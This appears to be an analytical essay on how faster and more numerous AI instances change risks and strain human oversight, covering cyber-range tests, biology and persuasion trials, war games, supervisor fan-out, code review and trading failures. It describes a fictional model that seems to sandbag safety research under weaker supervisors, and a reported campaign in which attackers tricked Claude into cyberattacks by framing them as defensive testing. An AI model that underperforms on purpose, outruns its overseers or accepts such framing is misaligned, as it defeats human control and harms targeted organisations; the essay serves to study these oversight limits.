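OpenBrain also uses its older models to supervise the newer ones. These supervisors run at machine speed, so they can notice problems overnight. In the story, they notice that the September model performs better on some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as though it had been holding back. But each supervisor is less capable than the model it watches, and it reports to people. The safety team writes a memo, somebody leaks it to a newspaper, and Congress demands documents. A joint committee of company and government representatives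 then has to decide whether to stop using the model.

The argument against pausing wins because a Chinese company is two months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders fear that a pause would give it the lead. When research runs 50 times as fast, two months of it equals years of progress at the normal pace, so a pause seems to sacrifice the most just when people most need time to think. This is a fictional scenario whose writers chose how the committee would vote, and they also wrote an ending in which the company slows down.

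Some preparation can shorten the delay. In August, officials and the company agree on an emergency shutdown procedure for any data centre that shows signs of suspicious activity, so they don't have to devise one during a crisis. Someone still has to decide whether the signs are suspicious enough to use it. In October, the committee meets to consider the memo and votes six to four to carry on.

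## Tests of which dangerous tasks speed shortens

Forecasts of fast AI research depend on guesses about a workforce that doesn't exist yet. For several other dangerous tasks, researchers have watched real models or people attempt something close to the task. Few of them aimed to study speed, but their results often show whether the time was spent on thinking, which a faster model would shorten, or on waiting.

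### Breaking into a network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete all 32 steps, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts.

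Much of an attack like this is dependent thinking, because an intruder can't plan a route through the inner parts of a network before seeing them. A fast instance should therefore have an advantage. But neither publication reports how long the runs took. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens and plotted steps completed against tokens used, so a model that took an hour would score the same as one that took a week.

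MindStudio, a software company, reports second-hand that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve an AISI puzzle that would take a human expert about 12 hours, which makes the model about 70 times as fast. The puzzle involved working out how a program functions, which requires no waiting for other people. It is also a single result that AISI chose to highlight, so it is weak evidence about the typical task.

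In December 2026, AISI published clock times for a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security and no planted way in. The times and costs in the table are from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the counts are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

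| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer Astra took a little over a third of the time, and its cost fell by nearly as much. Writing faster would not by itself have lowered the cost much, so unless OpenAI also cut its prices, most of the gain probably came from reaching the goal with less work.

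An office that is empty from six in the evening until nine in the morning is unattended for 15 hours, about as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours. The time saved by a faster service would depend on how much of the run the model spent waiting for programs. If waiting took 12% of the time, the larger of the two estimates for office tasks, running the model 4.5 times as fast would cut the run to about five hours. An attack begun at six would then end before midnight. If waiting took half of the time, the attack would still need more than nine hours.

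More copies could save about as much time by making separate attempts in parallel. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Starting all 12 runs together would therefore have produced a success in about a third of the median time. Amdahl's law misses this effect because it assumes that every instance takes the same route. Copies also make up for unreliability. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, ten attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success.

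Both calculations assume that nobody is defending the network. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and AISI didn't penalise models for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. Against a real security team, 12 intruders would be much easier to notice than one, and catching one might lead the team to lock out the rest. Copies would lose some of their advantage, while a single fast intruder would have done more of its work by the time anybody looked at the first alarm. AISI, quoted in Mathur's article, says that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" detection and any security team on duty.

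The test also favoured the models in other ways. A configuration error let them reach internal systems from the start, and AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse. Peter Haigh, a technical official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against taking the result as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He still advised organisations to fix known weaknesses within hours instead of days.

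*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes a test that is closer to a race between attacker and defender. Earlier simulations were static during the attack, and AI attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of attempts, depending on the scenario. The new design adds AI defenders that monitor the network, strengthen it and respond during the attack. Response time then depends partly on the defenders' thinking speed, and improvements in the underlying models help both sides.

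Attacks on many organisations at once need less speed, because each network is a separate problem and an attacker with 1,000 instances can work on 1,000 networks in parallel. Each victim has as much time to respond as if it were attacked alone, but the security companies and government agencies that help victims have to deal with all of them in the same week.

### Growing things in a laboratory

The worry about biological weapons is that a chatbot could give an untrained person skills that used to require years in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet and the best language models of summer 2025, and the rest could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions and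 attempt harmless tasks that resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the three central tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference well within chance. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though that difference could also be chance. The AI group succeeded at this roughly six days sooner, which is unlikely to be chance.

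Faster answers can't explain much of those six days. Participants sent the models an average of 23 messages a day. Even if each reply had taken a minute, they would have waited 23 minutes in a four-hour session, so an instant model could have saved them less than a tenth of their time. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group also needed fewer attempts. Repeating a failed attempt at growing cells takes days, because the cells must grow again. Good advice shortens the work by preventing such failures, and the model's speed has almost no effect on this.

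Other results suggest that thinking wasn't the main obstacle. People who used AI more heavily were not detectably more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands. In another task, the AI group ordered materials sooner but was no more likely to order the right ones, since the models often gave wrong answers. Participants also had to wait up to a day for an outside company to check samples from that task.

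More AI copies wouldn't have helped either, although more people working at more benches might have. The trial is limited as evidence about 2026 because its models are more than a year old and so few people finished that it could have missed a moderate benefit. Its central estimate, calculated after the fact, is that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Better models might raise that figure, but they would do so by being right more often, and the cells would still grow at the same rate.

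### Changing somebody's mind

Persuasion can go no faster than the other person reads, a limit that laboratory work lacks. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paired members of the British public with either an AI or a human persuader for a text conversation about a policy. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could earn bonuses.

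The AI still won. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The AI led these coached debaters by 4.1 points.

In the earlier conversations, debaters had taken 95 seconds to write about 54 words per message, while the AI had written 294 words with a delay of less than a second. In the same experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI held to about the debaters' message length and delay. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.6.

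Because the experiment limited speed and length together, it can't show which one mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues credit the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across all human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far people changed their minds, and the claims' accuracy mattered less.

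Message length and speed are hard to separate in a live conversation. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word message would take almost nine minutes to write, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A persuader therefore has to write fairly quickly to send long messages, unless the text is already written. The experiment didn't let people paste text.

Further speed would add almost nothing to a conversation with a person. Someone reading 300 words a minute needs about a minute for a message of 294 words. GPT-5.6 Sol on standard service, at 102 tokens a second, could write it in about four seconds. A model ten times as fast would save three or four seconds in a conversation already limited by the person's reading speed. Ordinary models have written faster than people read for some time, so Ultrafast services don't change this advantage.

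Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid replies may also have left people less opportunity to think of objections. If so, the change of mind should have been shallow and should have faded sooner than the change from human persuaders. Instead, it lasted at least as well. When the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4.

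More copies do matter here, because each can talk to a different person. At 14 minutes per conversation, one instance can hold about 100 conversations a day, so reaching a million people in a day would take roughly 10,000 instances. Because the effects fade this much, a campaign would probably need to reach the same people repeatedly or shortly before they vote.

### Moves and countermoves in a crisis

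In a military crisis, each side decides its next move after seeing the other's last one. If each government takes an hour over every decision, ten moves on each side take 20 hours, and leaders have time to telephone one another. If automated systems take six seconds per decision, the same exchange takes two minutes. Extra copies can't shorten it, because each decision depends on the one before.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a war game in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The report concluded that the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines in order to signal resolve. Commanders who show they are serious by giving machines more freedom therefore leave themselves less time to change their minds.

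The evidence is suggestive at best. RAND calls the work exploratory, and a war game can't show how often real crises would go the same way. Its researchers also thought machines would be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signs that an opponent wants to de-escalate. A system with that weakness could escalate at any speed, although a slow one would give its commanders more time to correct the misunderstanding. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the American policy institute CSIS, describes the wider fear of "flash wars" and lists the speed of autonomous weapons as one of several routes to unintended escalation.

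Newer games put language models in command. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed nations in a crisis over a long-standing border dispute. They say nobody knows why the models escalate, and they call for research into the cause. Until the cause is known, it is hard to predict how much a slower pace would help. If models escalate because of what they learned in training, they may make the same choices even with a day to think. If they escalate because they misread the other side, a delay helps only if a person uses it to check their reading.

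Ships and troops take hours or days to move, but missiles, drones and attacks on computer networks involve much less delay. The risk from speed is therefore greatest when governments have already put weapons in place and given machines permission to use them.

### Ranking the risks

The AI news site The Decoder reports that AISI found extra computation helps AI agents most when they can check their own work, for example by running a program, and barely helps when feedback is missing or slow. Faster thinking should help in the same cases, because an instance can use more thinking only if it learns from the outside world at a similar pace. The table ranks six risks by how much more dangerous a faster model would make them, from largest effect to smallest.

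| Risk | What sets the pace | More speed | More copies | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial trading | Acting on a price before rivals do | Shortens it greatly | Don't win a race to the same trade | Strong commercial demand for speed |
| Automated military exchange | Each side's reply to the other's last move | Shortens it greatly | Don't shorten it | One exploratory war game |
| Attack on a defended network | Dependent steps and waiting for programs | Shortens it | May produce an early success, but are easier to notice | Clock times from tests without human defenders |
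| AI research | Dependent thinking, then experiments | Shortens it until chips run short | Shorten it less | Forecasts and five interviews |
| Persuading one person | The listener's reading | No gain beyond reading speed | Reach more people | Experiment with a slowed AI |
| Biological weapons | Laboratory work and practical skill | Hardly shortens it | Hardly shorten it | Indirect, from a randomised trial |

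Trading ranks first because the whole task can consist of reacting, without waiting for anything. The military case comes close, but it involves more physical movement, and governments can decide to keep people in the exchange. I rank network attacks above AI research because an attacker can test an idea in seconds, while testing a new way to train a model can take days of scarce computing time.

 

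The order does not reflect how bad each outcome would be. A fast trading system can lose a great deal of money, while a successful biological attack could kill many people even if someone prepared it slowly. AI research also adds to the other risks, since better models may be better at hacking or give more accurate laboratory advice.

The evidence is weakest for the tasks where speed seems to matter most, such as network attacks. Hackenburg and colleagues varied an AI's speed and measured the result, but on a task where extra speed soon stops helping. A similar experiment on network attacks would run the same model at several speeds against the same human defenders.

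### Passing a test at one speed

If a model can't carry out some step of an attack however long it thinks, thinking faster won't help. But speed could make a model dangerous after it has passed a safety test if it failed the dangerous task only because it ran out of tokens, or if it completed the task too slowly to worry anyone.

Evaluators usually limit tokens, sometimes tightly. For one set of short hacking tasks, AISI allows 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. It rates each task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need. In other tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. If a security team leaves an intruder only a fixed number of hours, a faster intruder can use more tokens in that time. Running ten times as fast is equivalent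 to doubling the token budget a little over three times, if the model can use all the extra thinking.

Long tasks may need faster thinking most. AISI compared human working time with token use on 289 software and hacking tasks. According to The Decoder, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. Token use therefore grows much faster than human time.

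In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 a second. That is far more than the model could have written in a single chain, so most of them were probably earlier text that it reread at each step. At the same rate, a thousand tokens would take less than a second, a million about 13 minutes, and a billion almost nine days. By this rough measure, the model would be far faster than a person on a one-minute task and about five times as fast on an hour's task, but slower on a week's work. Newer models may need far fewer tokens than the trend suggests. But if the pattern holds even loosely, serving a model several times faster could make it faster than an expert, rather than slower, on the long tasks that are hardest to cover in safety tests.

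Safety thresholds can miss the effect of speed too. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes when OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as Critical, a level it has since assigned to GPT-6 Astra. The model must be able either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition has a time limit, so a model that needs a month meets the threshold as fully as one that needs an afternoon. This rule is cautious, but a model that falls just short stays below the threshold on paper even if OpenAI later runs it six times as fast.

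There is a reasonable case for leaving speed out of capability thresholds. Serving speeds change with every new chip and price list, so a threshold that depended on them would need constant revision. Stolen or openly published weights can also run at whatever speed their new owner's hardware allows. A threshold based on what the model can do regardless of speed avoids these problems, as long as evaluators give the model enough tokens to show what it can do.

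The gap matters more for decisions that rely on people catching an attack in time. Suppose a company judged GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours in Zero Energy to be slow enough for a security team that checks its alarms once a day. Ultrafast runs that model up to six times as fast. If 12% of the original run was waiting that Ultrafast doesn't shorten, the attack would take about 11 hours at full speed, and the team might find it only after it was over. Because the model's weights would be the same, a company that retests only new models would have no reason to test it again.

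Tests with live participants reflect the effect of the AI's speed even if nobody planned to measure it. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI replied as fast as it would in ordinary use, and Hong and colleagues' novices worked with real cells for eight weeks. Simulated hacking and programming tasks don't reflect speed unless the evaluator records the clock time, as AISI did for Zero Energy. If the evaluator also recorded how much of that time the model spent waiting for other programs, a company could estimate the result at a new speed without rerunning the test.

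## Studies of people supervising fast machines

The simulated attacks on Zero Energy had no human defenders, so they couldn't show how quickly a security team would react. Researchers have timed human reactions much more thoroughly in partly self-driving cars, and roboticists have measured how many machines one person can look after.

### Taking back the wheel

When an automated car meets something it can't handle, the driver has to take over. Take-over time runs from the warning, or the first sign of danger, until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Take-over time averaged 2.72 seconds, and the averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

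Drivers who were holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer to react. In a few studies, drivers who closed their eyes beforehand took 1.19 seconds longer. Drivers reacted 1.41 seconds more slowly to a warning they could only see than to one they could hear or feel, though this also rests on a few studies. With practice, drivers reacted about a second faster the second time.

Drivers also took longer to take over when they had more time before the danger arrived, by 1.35 seconds on average, and the slowest group of all had a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people with time to spare check their mirrors and settle into position before they act. Drivers in a hurry skip these steps, and some studies found that they braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 11 experiments, which concluded that less than seven seconds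 was too little for a fully distracted driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang et al., 2025) also links longer warnings with slower but better take-overs.

A faster machine leaves its supervisors less time, so they probably respond sooner but with less thought. But they can't speed up indefinitely. In 2.72 seconds, a model running at 750 tokens a second writes about 2,000 tokens, or 1,500 words, which would take a person five minutes to read.

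These averages understate the danger. Accidents come from the slowest drivers, such as one who has fallen asleep, and the averages leave out people who never reacted. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where drivers may feel less urgency. Driving is also easier to supervise than an AI agent, because the driver already knows how to drive and can usually see the danger, while someone supervising an agent first has to find out what it has done.

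### Attention while nothing happens

Some automated cars require the driver to keep watching the road, while others let the driver look away until a warning sounds. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, in otherwise similar conditions, drivers take over in 1.62 seconds in the first kind and 2.15 in the second. Supervising an AI system that is usually right is most like a long uneventful journey, but they couldn't test whether drivers respond more slowly after one, because few papers recorded the journey's length or how drowsy the drivers were.

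Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, studied operators who each supervised several drones. Even in a highly automated arrangement, where the drones managed themselves and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, one person could manage 36% fewer drones than a model without delays predicted. This was because operators lost track of what the drones were doing and were slow to notice when one needed help.

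### How many machines one person can supervise

Roboticists call the number of machines that one person can supervise at once fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a formula that comes to

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work alone before it needs attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes. If a robot can work for 60 minutes and then needs five minutes of a person's time, each cycle takes 65 minutes, so one person can attend to 13 such robots before the first needs help again.

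Operators spend most of their interaction time thinking. Olsen and Goodrich divide this time into choosing which robot to help, remembering or working out its situation, deciding what it should do, and giving the instruction. Better robots can be left alone for longer. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) use the time a robot can be left alone, called neglect time, to work out how much attention an operator has left for other robots.

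In their 2004 paper *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. Volunteers could use up to 18 robots at once and steered them by dragging markers around a screen. Some early volunteers took their payment without really trying, so Olsen and Wood switched to races with cash prizes. People kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way around nearby obstacles.

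In another set of races, Olsen and Wood changed only the robots' speed. The table gives the results for robots that stopped at obstacles and for robots that bounced off them. The last column is the speed multiplied by the number of moving robots, a rough measure of how much ground they covered together.

| Robot | Speed | Robots kept moving | Speed × robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 3 | 2.54 | 7.6 |
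| Stops at obstacles | 9 | 0.89 | 8.0 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 3 | 4.44 | 13.3 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 9 | 1.97 | 17.7 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 15 | 1.62 | 24.3 |

Tripling the speed of the simpler robots barely increased the ground they covered. They reached obstacles sooner, and the person couldn't keep even one of them moving all the time. The bouncing robots needed less help, but at five times the speed they covered only 1.8 times as much ground.

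Part of that gain came from the people, whose effort per intervention fell by 28% between the slowest and fastest bouncing robots, probably because they had fewer robots to keep track of. A person supervising one fast machine might save time in the same way, by staying with a single line of work.

The simulated robots never crashed, so at worst a neglected robot stood still. An AI agent that has misunderstood its task may keep going, and then neglect does more harm than just wasting time.

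### The same sum at AI speeds

The extension of this formula to AI speed is the writer's own, and it has no experiment with language models behind it. It assumes that an instance can do a fixed amount of work before it needs checking, as Steinhardt also supposed, and that the check takes a person equally long at any speed. If S is the speed ratio,

fan-out = NT/(S × IT) + 1

The table uses the earlier figures of 60 minutes of work at human pace and a five-minute check. The last two columns compare each instance's progress with that of a checked instance working at human pace.

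| Speed ratio | Work between checks takes | Instances one person can supervise | Progress with the check | Progress without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 13 | 1× | 1.1× |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 2.2 | 5.9× | 10.8× |
| 100 | 36 seconds | 1.1 | 11.6× | 108× |

At 100 times human speed, each round takes 5.6 minutes instead of 65, so the instance gets through its work only 11.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast instance could work at most 13 times as fast, because the five-minute check remains.

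Gwern warned that faster machines give operators an incentive to replace the human, and the table shows how strong that incentive could be. At human pace, dropping the human check saves five minutes in every 65. At 100 times human pace, dropping it makes the work more than nine times as fast.

Speed doesn't increase the amount of work one person can check. In every row of the table, a five-minute check covers an hour's worth of work, so an hour of checking covers 12 hours' worth. In an hour, 13 instances at human pace each move a separate project forward by about 55 minutes' worth of work, while one instance at 100 times that pace moves a single project forward by almost 11 hours' worth. The person checking the fast instance sees every stage of its project, but has five minutes to understand each one and almost no time to think between them.

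Real supervisors would manage less than this. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) summarizes work by Cummings and Mitchell on how long drones wait for their operator. A drone may have to wait while the operator deals with other drones, notices that it needs help, or works out a solution. Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. A cut that large would leave the supervisor in the example with about four instances at human pace instead of 13. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) also finds that older fan-out models are too optimistic, partly because they mix up what the robot can do with how people behave.

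A reviewer's delay in noticing that an instance has finished matters more at high speed. A five-minute delay makes a round take 8% longer at human pace, but 89% longer at 100 times that pace. The delay wastes only time if the instance waits for its reviewer, but an instance that carries on would do more than eight hours' worth of human-pace work unchecked in those five minutes.

### Reviewing software that AI writes

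Software developers submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague normally has to read before the change becomes part of the program. Researchers can count these reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's output within a year by using AI.

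The company reached that level in ten months. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average in early 2025. That figure covers the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months. Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

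The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which people left written comments fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, and they quickly approved most of the extra work.

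The company's losses are harder to determine. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they couldn't measure service failures or how hard the code will be to maintain. The company also had many new projects and no limit on AI spending, so others may see smaller gains in output.

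### Speed or volume?

Most of the extra load on these reviewers came from volume. Pull requests are largely separate, so reviewers can divide them up, and additional reviewers absorbed part of the increase. He and colleagues had records of how much code the AI tools wrote and what developers spent on the tools, but the records can't show whether a developer produced more because each instance was fast or because several ran at once.

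The effect of speed is visible in how the time was spent. The table compares AI-written pull requests with other pull requests by the same person in the same month, adjusted for size.

| Stage | Time for AI-written changes |
|---|---|
| From first saved version to submission | 3% shorter |
| From submission to first human review | 15% longer |
| From first human review to the end | 20% longer |

The AI's speed had little effect on the first stage, although that measure leaves out any writing done before the developer first saved the work. The human stages took longer. In 2026, the slowest tenth of changes that a person reviewed with comments took about 73 hours or more from start to finish, up from about 63 before the volume increased. An AI that wrote code instantly would barely shorten that time.

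The company's overall times improved in 2026, but only because fewer changes went through careful human review. We would expect this from the fan-out calculation, since skipping the check saves the most time when the machine's part is already short. The volume of changes also reduced careful review, because reviewers had too much to read. One company's records aren't enough to separate the effects of speed and volume.

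Evidence from public projects points more towards the number of copies than towards their speed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI software from 224 organisations. Someone other than the developer reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and typically 8.1 percentage points fewer of those that did. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can explain at most the drop since then.

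*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed faster than those that people or AI wrote alone, and that most closed without explicit review. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took longer, and people reviewed them about as often as other changes by the same developers. The open-source pull requests may therefore have closed quickly because nobody looked at them, so their speed is little evidence of how fast people can review.

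### Reviewing with AI summaries

Even the five-minute check in the example is too short for a reviewer to read everything the instance writes. An instance that thinks at human pace, about 380 words a minute, writes about 22,800 words in an hour. Reading them would take 76 minutes, and a reviewer can read only about 1,500 in five. The check is possible only if the reviewer looks at the finished result or at an account of how the instance reached it.

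An AI can write that account in seconds. If a good account cut the check from five minutes to one, an instance at 100 times human speed would finish a round in 1.6 minutes, about 41 times as fast as the original arrangement. AI help with review thus recovers much of the speed lost to a compulsory check. But the reviewer then relies on the account to approve the work, and may miss a mistake it leaves out, especially if the same model did the work and wrote the account.

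A summary is safer when it tells the reviewer where to look. Olsen and Goodrich describe a guard whose screen shows each security camera in turn for an equal time, so a fast intruder can slip past while the guard is looking at another camera's picture. Software that picks out the pictures with the most movement would help, but on a windy night it would mostly show waving trees. AI review can similarly point a person to the one worrying step among hundreds, but the person will probably never see a step that it wrongly classifies as normal.

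Random checks offer some protection against this. Suppose the reviewer reads a one-minute summary every round and also makes the full five-minute check in one round out of ten, chosen at random. At 100 times human speed, an average round takes 2.1 minutes, so the work still goes about 31 times as fast as in the original arrangement. A mistake missing from the summaries would last ten rounds on average before a full check, and by then ten hours' worth of work might depend on it.

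The amount of work to undo would be the same at human pace, because the timing of the checks depends on how much work is done rather than how much time passes. But those ten rounds would take about ten hours at human pace, and a colleague or customer might notice the problem first. At 100 times human pace, they would take 21 minutes.

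## Recorded cases of automated systems outrunning people

Trading firms and stock exchanges were supervising software that acted faster than their staff years before language models existed, and regulators have reconstructed two of the worst failures almost minute by minute. AI agents have a shorter record, but in July 2026 hundreds of agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems. OpenAI and outside investigators have both published timelines of the break-in.

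### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The trouble began in the E-Mini, a contract that traders use to bet on the S&P 500 index of large companies. A firm trying to protect itself against falling prices had started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4 billion. The program sold an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

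High-frequency traders absorbed the selling for nine minutes and then sold heavily for three. Their trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster. For the next minute and a half, the high-frequency traders mostly passed contracts back and forth among themselves. Duffy (2010), who testified to a Senate committee on behalf of CME Group, the exchange's owner, described a final drop of 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second.

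At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33. This account comes from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, which Mother Jones (2010) quotes. The selling program that set off the fall was still running when the recovery began, and it continued until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

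The five-second pause was barely twice as long as a driver needs to take back the wheel, and far too short for a person to work out why a market was collapsing. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting traders enter, change and cancel orders. The regulators' staff, in a passage that Misunderstood Finance (2010) reproduces, add that a pause gives algorithms time to reset. The programs probably benefited more than the people did, because each had been reacting to prices that the others had just set, and the halt broke that loop.

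Speed mattered here, as it would in an automated military exchange, because each move was a response to the last. The number of trading firms also mattered. Duffy counted more than 250 active in the contract during that hour.

The five-second halt did not cover individual shares, where there was a second shortage of buyers at about the same time. An advisory committee later judged that the halt had worked well but might be too short if major news moved the market, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The fall had lasted minutes, and the regulators' staff published their explanation almost five months later, on 30 September.

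### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in one morning.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new software in stages on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but a change in 2005 had disabled its count of shares, and Knight never retested the function. The new software reused the old function's switch.

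Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the error between 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and people generally didn't read them.

After the opening, the missed server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which produced four million trades in 154 companies' shares in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account as the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where these came from because the account held positions from several sources. Their monitoring tool also lagged, raised no alarms and did not display the limits. Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers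 fail in the same way.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. Positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit would have acted within about one second.

The failure at Knight depended more on throughput than on serial speed. The faulty orders did not build on one another, and the fault was that the server did not account for the trades it had already made. Ten servers, each running at a tenth of the speed, would have done the same damage. If the faulty system had sent orders at a tenth of the rate and staff had still taken 45 minutes to stop it, Knight would have ended up with about a tenth of the positions.

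### Why the exchange's halt worked

The exchange's software measured one number at a point every order had to pass through, and it could act without identifying why the price was falling. A false alarm would have delayed traders by five seconds. Knight's staff tried to diagnose the fault first, which cost the firm an average of $10 million a minute. The SEC found that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

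These programs are only a partial guide to AI agents. They followed fixed rules, and the selling program did not try to get around the halt. Their harm also appeared in prices and positions, which a computer can check against a limit. An agent that meets an obstacle can look for another route, and the harm it does may look like ordinary work until somebody reads the details.

### An espionage campaign

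In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service, which it described two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and links to the Chinese state tricked Anthropic's model Claude into treating its cyberattacks as defensive testing. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies.

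If people's share of the work matched their share of the time, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup from a faster model to between five and ten times. But the two shares may be very different. For example, a person may need only one minute to approve a step but leave the model waiting all night.

The campaign's breadth, 30 separate targets, owes more to the number of AI copies than to their speed. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers used its service. If attackers ran a model on their own hardware, the developer would not see their activity.

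### The intrusion at Hugging Face

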